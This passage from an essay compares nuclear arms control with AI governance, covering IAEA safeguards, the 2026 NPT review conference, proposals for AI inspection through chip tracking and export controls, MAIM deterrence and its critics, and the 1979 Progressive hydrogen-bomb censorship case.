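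The agency therefore also monitors the routes by which plutonium could leave a plant. Inspectors seal containers, install cameras, and stay permanently at the biggest plants. If cameras cover every route, an uncertainty of 80 kg in the accounts matters much less. But inspectors cannot stop a government that decides to take the material openly. They can report it to the agency's board, which can report it to the Security Council. The system is meant to give other governments time to act, and the outcome then depends on whether they do.

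### The line between peaceful and military use

Röhrlich argues that the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology was never as clear as critics of the nuclear model for AI often claim. These critics doubt that the model is useful because they see no such line in AI. Governments drew the nuclear line through political, legal and technical negotiation, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been disputes about where it lies. They adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most secure.

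Of every thousand atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share by removing other atoms. To make reactor fuel that is 4% uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 825 of them. Removing another 167 or so would bring the uranium to 90%, the usual level for weapons. So a country that makes its own reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for weapons, and can do the rest with the same machines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members a right to peaceful nuclear energy but doesn't mention enrichment. Iran says this right includes enrichment, and the United States has often denied that it does.

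Some of the numbers are conventions too. The agency classes uranium as highly enriched from 20%, although the metal's properties don't change abruptly at that point. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, two American arms control analysts, argued in the 1990s that 8 kg of plutonium was too high because a skilled designer would need much less. The 1946 consultants had relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing in other isotopes to make reactor fuel unsuitable for bombs. Within weeks, government scientists cautioned that this would delay a bomb-maker but not stop one.

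Röhrlich is right about the line, but physics helped the negotiators because, wherever they drew it, inspectors had a metal they could weigh. Negotiators can disagree about whether Iran should be allowed to enrich uranium to 4% or 20%, but both sides can measure the enrichment level.

### What inspectors missed and what they found

Iraq was a party to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the nuclear material it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had also run a secret enrichment programme, partly at the same site. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which hardly anyone was looking for because the Americans had used it at Oak Ridge and then abandoned it as wasteful.

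The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires governments that accept it to provide much more information and admit inspectors to places they have not declared. Inspectors also began wiping surfaces to collect dust, because a few particles can reveal what a building once contained. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it.

Soon after inspectors arrived in North Korea in 1992, their analysis of plutonium samples contradicted the government's claim that it had separated plutonium only once. North Korea refused them access to two waste sites. It froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States in 1994, but left the treaty in 2003 after that deal collapsed, and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given other governments more than ten years' warning, but those governments could not agree on anything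 that stopped the programme. According to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, North Korea now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

Fissile material has also become easier to make. In 1946 Barnard and colleagues expected enrichment plants to stay huge but added that this was "not a law of nature". Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed, later made possible much smaller plants that used far less power. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network went on to sell the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran built one of its plants inside a mountain at Fordow. Western governments exposed it in 2009, before it was running, through intelligence work rather than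 routine inspection. Fissile material has stayed scarce enough for nuclear control to depend on it for eighty years, though it is less scarce than it was.

### Nine nuclear-armed states instead of twenty

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four at the time, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. SIPRI counts nine today: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three that never joined it, and North Korea.

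*Risky Business*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than were forecast, but that doesn't show what kept the number low. Kennedy's forecast described what might happen "unless we are successful", and he had an interest in making it sound alarming. Countries also chose whether to join the treaty. Those that didn't want a bomb lost little by signing, so most members would have no bomb even if the treaty had no effect.

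The countries that changed their minds are better evidence, and they had various reasons:

| Country | What it gave up | What probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan | Weapons programmes, in the 1970s and 1980s | American pressure; both relied on the United States for defence |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs, around 1990 | The end of the war in Angola and of white rule |
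| Argentina and Brazil | Rival programmes, by 1991 | Civilian government, and an agreement to inspect each other |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Soviet warheads on their territory, by 1996 | Money, recognition and security promises; Russia kept control of the launch codes |
| Libya | A programme based on Khan's equipment, in 2003 | Relief from sanctions and fear of attack |

Alliances explain better than the treaty does why South Korea and Taiwan didn't build nuclear weapons, and the same is probably true of West Germany and Japan. Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other before either had joined the treaty. But their agreement worked in the same way as the treaty, since each country could stop preparing for the other's bomb once it could check that there wasn't one. The treaty offers that reassurance to nearly every country at once. It also made American pressure easier to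 apply, because an ally that wanted a bomb had to break a promise to get one. The treaty and the alliances probably depended on each other. If so, nobody can say how much each contributed.

Luck played some part as well. Inspectors discovered the full extent of Iraq's programme only because Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Luck may be an even bigger reason that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The treaty had limited the number of countries with such systems, but it had no influence on Petrov's decision.

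It also did not keep the arsenals small. The world's total peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and has fallen to about 12,187. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 of these are on high alert, and expects the total to start rising again soon. Later events have also made disarmament look less attractive. Russia invaded Ukraine after promising to respect its borders. In Libya, rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, eight years after he gave up his nuclear weapons programme.

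### The treaty after its 2026 review conference

The members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. Their latest conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important obstacle was a line saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on the line. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft forward because he saw no consensus.

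Even with agreement on Iran, the draft might have achieved little. Wan argues that the dispute obscured its other shortcomings. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that negotiators had already removed language expressing concern about North Korea's programme. They had also dropped a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty that limited their arsenals, which expired in February 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that the five recognised nuclear powers forced the removal of language asking them to begin disarmament talks.

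*A Broken Bargain?*, by the British think tank BASIC, attributes the underlying problem to a habit of treating the treaty's linked promises as separate. The five powers want everyone else to keep the promise not to build weapons while they put off their own promise to disarm. Other members have good reason to resent this, but most still have a reason to stay, because a neighbour's bomb would endanger them whether or not the five disarm. The treaty remains in force without an agreed document, and the next conference is due in 2031. Chatham House recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus in 1985, even though their arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq.

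Iran is the more immediate test. In June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. It stopped cooperating with inspectors and has since let them into undamaged sites only occasionally. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A similar report in 2006 led to sanctions, but this time Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the Council. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto, though that would not have made the great powers agree.

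The attacks on Iran damaged its plants but undermined inspection, and the agency lost track of the uranium. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany noted that inspectors had lacked continuous knowledge of the stockpile for about 18 months (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). The agency could no longer rule out that some of Iran's declared material had gone missing. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it is under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Members of its parliament have drafted bills to leave the treaty but are waiting for the country's leaders to decide, according to a senior lawmaker (TASS, *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). North Korea is so far the only member to have announced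 its withdrawal and gone through with it.

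## Plans for AI modelled on nuclear control: inspectors, chips and deterrence

Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count what they are looking for, but governments have still often failed to act on their reports. People who want to model AI control on nuclear control disagree about which part to copy. They have proposed an inspection agency, controls on advanced chips like those on uranium, and a form of deterrence between rival powers.

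### What researchers use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many use that history for purposes other than finding an institution to copy. Some borrow ideas, such as deterrence, to describe competition between countries. Others look for mistakes to avoid, or cite the bold plans of the 1940s to argue that equally bold plans for AI should be considered. Hatz argues that none of these uses requires AI and nuclear technology to be very similar, so critics who only list the differences miss much of the comparison's value.

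The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the American bomb project. He thinks the main ideas behind a very powerful AI system would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. Some people have suggested that developers could leave safety research until just before they build such a system, but Ord thinks this would fail because rival teams would be close behind, leaving little time for the research.

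Hatz is right that failures can be instructive, but a warning from nuclear history, like a recommendation, applies to AI only if the same cause is present in both cases. Ord's warning applies because ideas can leak from an AI company as they did from Los Alamos. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, draw a less secure lesson from the Baruch Plan. They say the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that an AI agreement which locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. But if Stalin would have refused even a fair plan, fair terms may not be enough for AI either. Hatz left out works that did not engage closely with nuclear history or make recommendations for AI, so the remaining authors were likely to find the comparison useful.

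### An inspection agency for AI

*Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson, 2023) proposes copying how the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, is organised. It argues that the agency's independence, legitimacy and combination of political and technical skill matter more than the differences between nuclear material and software. In 2003, while the United States was arguing for war, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The agency could contradict its most powerful member because it had its own inspectors and laboratories. Its independence gave governments better information but did not make them use it, and the war began anyway.

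Backovsky and Bryson contrast the agency with the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada launched in 2020 and which had 29 members by 2023. At the insistence of the first Trump administration, its terms of reference ruled out developing high-level norms or policy, so it could not have inspected anybody. Bryson was one of its first experts, nominated by Germany. She and Backovsky say that the partnership kept most experts apart from the governments they were supposed to advise and told them to choose their own projects, though this is largely one insider's view.

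They also want governments to start early, because the IAEA had 13 years to build expertise before it had to police the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An agency for AI would also need evidence it could check. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, notes that training a model for crime looks the same from outside as training one for the public good, because both need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Shavit proposes that chips should occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. Developers would keep a log of each training run, detailed enough for an inspector to confirm that the run produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

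Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. The chance that a random sample of *n* chips misses all 1,000 is about:

0.99^*n*

A sample of 300 chips therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one that worked on the forbidden run. Inspectors at a large reprocessing plant are worse off, because enough plutonium for several bombs can disappear within the measurement error. But if the forbidden run needed only ten chips, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 to have the same chance of finding one. The method works only while dangerous training needs many chips, and only for chips that the inspectors know about. Inspectors in Iraq before 1991 faced this second limit, because Iraq had equipment that it had not declared.

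Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies further difficulties. Centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, but nothing comparable escapes from a data centre. Inspectors can also check nuclear agreements without learning many valuable research secrets, whereas the log of a training run might contain a company's best methods. According to Hatz, Baker nevertheless thinks inspection could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons, provided governments focus on chips and develop the techniques in advance.

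*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, suggests a way to protect secrets during inspections. Arms controllers have developed "information barriers", which let an inspector check whether a warhead complies with an agreement without learning its design. A similar system for AI might report only whether a computation had followed the rules. The paper describes this idea as promising but still in need of work, and says that with current techniques, monitoring what chips are computing is probably too intrusive for an international agreement.

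Haydn Belfield proposes backing an inspection agency with an international agreement on chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), he says that governments don't need to commit soon, because the United States and its allies will probably strengthen their export controls anyway, which would preserve the option of using their control of the chip supply to support the agency later. Waiting will work only if chips remain a bottleneck for long enough.

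### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to regulate. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. Ideas and data are much harder to track or withhold. Very few companies can make the chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC produces most of those chips. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

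Controls on high-end chips for AI data centres would not affect most other computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They warn that this separation between AI and other computing may not last, because somebody might find a way to train dangerous models on many linked gaming chips.

Sastry and colleagues compare two production lines. Miners dig up uranium ore, and plants process and enrich it. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models. Each stage is slow, expensive and open to monitoring. But they add that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes the data that pass through it. This matters for control because chips that trained one model can train the next, whereas a bomb uses up its fissile material.

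They also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons, and the table adds two more, the cost of a second copy and the effect of better methods.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the input | Uranium and plutonium are radioactive | Chips are not, so they are harder to find at a border |
| Range of uses | Narrow for highly enriched uranium | Very wide for a capable model |
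| Making a second one | Takes as much fissile material again | Takes a copy of the weights |
| Leaked knowledge | A bomb design is not enough to build a bomb | Published weights let people skip the training |
| Input needed over time | Roughly constant | Falls as training methods improve |

The row on leaked knowledge probably weakens the comparison most. Control of fissile material can still work after some secrets leak, but control of chips fails if the weights leak, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. Sastry and colleagues therefore want strong security for weights, and want controls in place before dangerous models become widely available.

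They still find the nuclear record encouraging. No terrorist has used a nuclear weapon in nearly eighty years, while many countries have benefited from nuclear power. They think the controls probably deserve some of the credit, which is a fair claim as long as it isn't made any stronger.

### How quickly the bottleneck widens

Bomb designers can save some plutonium with a better design, but physics sets a limit to the savings. Training has no known limit of that kind. If researchers learn each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, a capability that needs 10^25 operations today will need the following after *t* years:

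10^25 ÷ 3^*t*

After three years, the same training would take about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, down from 10^25, a 27-fold reduction. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that speed, a developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 3,200 chips today, 120 in three years, and four or five in six years. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

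The threefold rate is an estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is close to a threefold fall each year. Over three years, the range implies that the compute needed would fall by a factor of between about 6 and nearly 150. Nobody knows whether past rates will continue, but even the slowest rate in that range would soon undermine a control that relied on a fixed amount of compute.

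Centrifuges made uranium enrichment easier too, but that took decades, and it did not much reduce the amount of material that a bomb needs.

Controls on chips can still buy time. Better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so a country with fewer chips stays behind, although it eventually reaches the level where the leader is now. If it has *k* times less compute than the leader, and the compute it needs falls *g* times a year, the delay in years is:

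log *k* ÷ log *g*

If the country has a tenth of the leader's compute and methods improve threefold each year, it needs about 2.1 years to match the leader's present models, even if it never gets another chip. If its compute also doubles every year, the delay falls to 1.3 years. This assumes that it learns of new methods as soon as the leader does. Sastry and colleagues similarly conclude that compute controls may delay people's access to a capability rather than prevent it. They want governments and developers to use the delay, and the powerful chips they still control, to prepare defences.

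This counts against Belfield's view that a decision on the agency can wait. If an AI agency took 13 years to mature, as the IAEA did, and the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, that compute would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million before the agency was mature. Progress will probably not continue that fast for so long, but an agency founded late could easily begin work after the dangerous capability already required too little compute for it to inspect.

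### American export controls on chips

The United States began to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips in October 2022. Shavit notes that the Commerce Department worried partly about China using them to develop weapons or commit human rights abuses. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to comply with the controls. The department extended the controls to these chips a year later. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) accuses Nvidia of repeatedly circumventing the controls, though the modified chips were lawful when Nvidia sold them.

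Policy then changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, but by August it had agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The Commerce Department formalised this as a policy of case-by-case review in January 2026. By then China was discouraging its own companies from buying American chips. Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 sales forecast, HotHardware reported.

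The export controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), point to reports of large-scale smuggling. They also expect Chinese firms to catch up in chip-making, because a ban gives them a strong commercial reason to. They think export controls provide a temporary advantage, and that governments have to decide how to use it.

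In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower reported cost. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 H800s, chips that the first version of the controls allowed. R1 is therefore good evidence that better methods can make up for weaker chips. Although people often cite it as proof that the controls failed, it is only weak evidence about what a tighter ban would have done.

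These controls also place different conditions on buyers than nuclear safeguards do. Countries that accepted help with nuclear power usually also had to accept inspectors. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz summarises, follows that pattern. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict supplies to countries outside the group. The United States instead asked for a share of the revenue from H20 and H200 sales, which gives nobody a right to inspect how the chips are used.

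### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) drew on the Cold War for a plan that does not depend on a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country that alone had superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate every other. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expects such sabotage, none has much reason to start such a project.

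The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence. Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. The plan also includes talks about which projects would provoke an attack, and eventually shared inspections.

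MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation against a country that launches its missiles, whereas under MAIM rivals would strike first, to stop a project before it produced anything. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and offer American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel. They hope that the threat of sabotage will lead governments to accept verification, but the Iranian example is not encouraging, because the attacks of June 2025 made verification there harder.

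A data centre for frontier training contains billions of dollars' worth of hardware and gives off so much heat that it would be hard to bury the way Iran buried its plant at Fordow. But a missile strike on the data centre can't destroy a training method or a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, argues that deterrence depends on rivals being able to detect some stage of progress while they can still stop it, before anyone builds a system smarter than humans. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could detect it reliably. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he says that spies can count chips and data centres, but that a new algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.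 Progress may also come too fast for intelligence agencies to report it, and it may take place in many laboratories at once.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for superintelligence were rare. Suppose a government watches 1,000 projects and 50 of them are real bids. Its spies correctly flag nine in ten of the real ones, but also one in ten of the harmless ones. They will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones:

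45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

About two-thirds of the attacks would then hit harmless projects. A government might attack anyway if it thought a rival's superintelligence would be more than about three times as bad as the consequences of an attack. Arnold fears an even worse spiral, in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence on rivals would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is largely true, since governments already spy on one another's technology and some would consider sabotage whatever scholars recommended. But MAIM also makes sabotage easier to order by treating it as legitimate self-defence, so the doctrine adds some risk of its own.

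Another dispute is over what would justify an attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that disruption would clearly be justified at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their successors without human help. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. However, everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a company could automate its research gradually, and a rival might learn of it too late or not at all.

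In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined government from pursuing superintelligence, because it would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force such a government to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

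Better protection could make war more likely, though, even if each country has sensible reasons for improving its own defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising way to slow a race but doubts that it could stop progress permanently. If companies made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

### Critics who would drop the comparison

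Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear comparison as a basis for policy. They argue first that AI has many uses, most of them commercial, and is not itself a weapon. It may help someone build one, but so does a physics doctorate, and governments don't regulate degrees as they regulate weapons. But a doctorate takes years to earn and makes one person more capable, whereas anyone can copy a model. The main chip proposals also concern the training of a few very large models, so they would leave most uses of AI alone. The breadth of AI's uses is a strong reason to keep the controls narrow, especially since regulators will be tempted to widen them as training gets cheaper.

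Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House object in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that inspectors can find tiny traces of nuclear material, whereas AI is essentially software and may be impossible to contain. Backovsky and Bryson reply that all computing takes place on physical machines, which need space and energy. Afina and Lewis acknowledge that training can require supercomputers. Backovsky and Bryson's reply works for training frontier models, but not for models that people have already downloaded.

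Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They concede that superintelligence might be an exception. For other AI, the gradual rise gives countries a constant incentive to cheat a little on an agreement, but a little cheating brings only a small advantage, so the agreement could survive imperfect inspection. Some capabilities, such as knowing enough to help an amateur make a pathogen, would still be more like a bomb, because the harm depends on whether the amateur succeeds.

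Afina and Lewis add that there was no hard scientific evidence in 2023 that AI posed an existential risk, while the risk from nuclear weapons was known and quantifiable. They worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They are right that Hiroshima proved the danger of nuclear weapons to governments, and that AI's critics have no comparable proof. But nobody has measured the effects of a large nuclear war either, and estimates of how it would change the climate come from models. Governments that wait for proof of a harm too large for anyone to repair or pay for may get it only after the harm has happened.

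Klyman and Piliero, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, think nuclear control was easier because civil and military programmes are sharply distinct. They say extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but this is wrong, since Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to make reactor fuel. As Röhrlich argues, governments had to negotiate much of the distinction between civil and military uses. Klyman and Piliero are more convincing on who builds AI. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable machine learning models and governments only two, so an agreement between states would bind AI developers only if each state could control its own companies.

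One proposal is to restrict behaviour rather than the technology. Its models include the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. Such rules can last while the technology changes, but they work best when others can see who has broken them. It is easy to see a warship cut across another's path. The 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets by hacking was harder to check, and within about three years American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The Biological Weapons Convention, another model for the proposal, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

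The critics' other suggestions accept control in advance, at least for some products, but apply it to what companies sell rather than to who may own the chips. Afina and Lewis recommend something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. Horowitz and Kahn mention the same agency, along with international bodies for aviation and telecommunications. The agency must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, rather than relying on liability afterwards.

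### Proposals in 2026 for an agreed pace

All the international plans depend on governments wanting an agreement. In 2026, people inside the industry began to ask for one. In a July letter, employees called for an internationally agreed pace of AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised OpenAI would match this commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

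The evaluators would resemble the inspectors who stay permanently at the largest reprocessing plants. They could look at code and question staff, and so learn things that can't be detected from outside a data centre. But a company that admits them voluntarily can also send them away. A proposal published by AI Frontiers goes further. The United States and China would give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies instead of waiting for cheat-proof technology. That would remove much of the technical difficulty, but each government would have to let auditors trusted by its rival see its companies' most valuable secrets.

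The two governments have so far agreed to much less. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 26 September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

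The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is a nuclear precedent for a channel for incidents. It did not limit any weapon, but the two governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later, when each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

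## Publishing dangerous knowledge: the hydrogen bomb article of 1979 and downloadable AI models

A bomb design can be written down and published, so governments that want to control the bomb have sometimes tried to control the press too. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public sources, interviews and educated guesses. His editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons without protecting the country.

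The magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons programme, and asked it to check the facts. Officials answered that a significant part of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The editors declined, and the government sued. In late March Robert Warren, a federal judge, ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts. His opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), states that this was, as far as he knew, the first prior restraint of its kind in American history. In 1971 courts had stopped the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, for about two weeks before the Supreme Court allowed it.

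### Information that is secret from birth

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are "Restricted Data" unless officials have declassified them. This applies no matter who produced the data or how, so people call such information "born secret". A physics student who worked out a weapon design from library books would have created a state secret. She would break the law by publishing it if she had reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign country.

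Congress first adopted the rule in 1946, the same year the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants argued for controlling uranium. Ideas are harder to control than uranium because someone can learn an idea without taking it away from its owner, and a competent stranger can arrive at it independently.

### How Judge Warren weighed the risks

The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. Warren agreed that some of it was, but he could not find other ideas from it in print, and the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, supported him in a sworn statement. A correct summary can also be more dangerous than its sources because, as Warren argued, it takes skill to recognise which scattered facts matter and collect them.

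He did not think the article would let anybody make a weapon at home. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes a large industry and many talented scientists. But he thought the article might spare a medium-sized country some dead ends. He also did not see why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

What decided the case was the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would do serious damage to press freedom, which a later court could repair. If he wrongly allowed it, the mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Suppose that wrongly banning a text costs *c*, wrongly allowing it costs *h*, and the chance that it leads to the disaster is *p*. A ban is then the smaller expected mistake when:

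*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*)

If the disaster would be a million times worse than the censorship, a ban is justified once the chance of disaster exceeds about one in a million. Nobody can measure such a small chance, so an official using this argument can always justify a ban by describing a large enough catastrophe. Warren also skipped steps between the article and the war he weighed against press freedom. He found that the article might help a country move faster, but for war to follow, the country would have to want the bomb, have the fissile material, finish early because of the article, and then use the weapon or provoke someone else to use one.

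Still, the reasoning has some merit. If each of those four steps had a one in ten chance of happening, the chance of disaster would be one in 10,000, a hundred times the threshold. The reasoning is weaker where it assumes that a ban would prevent the disaster. If other people could work out the same thing from the same sources, silencing one magazine would only delay its release until one of them published it.

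### How the case ended

Warren tried to avoid ruling by proposing that five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, help the two sides agree on deletions. The idea came from the Federation of American Scientists, which warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The magazine's lawyer replied that the editors would not bargain over their constitutional rights. Warren said he had hoped to avoid a case that might set "a dangerous precedent", according to the Press's newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979).

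The secret then came out in pieces. A researcher working for the defence found a government report with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. It was there because officials had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected material on nuclear weapons, put much of the same information in a letter to a senator. On 16 September a small newspaper in Madison printed the letter, and the next day the government dropped its case, ending a ban that had lasted about six months.

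The appeal therefore never produced a ruling. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists only of an entry of 1 October dismissing it. No higher court decided whether the Constitution lets the government claim ownership of ideas that private citizens work out for themselves, or how much proof it needs before it can stop them from publishing. The magazine printed Morland's article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent in cases about classified information. Lawyers can cite it, but a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts.

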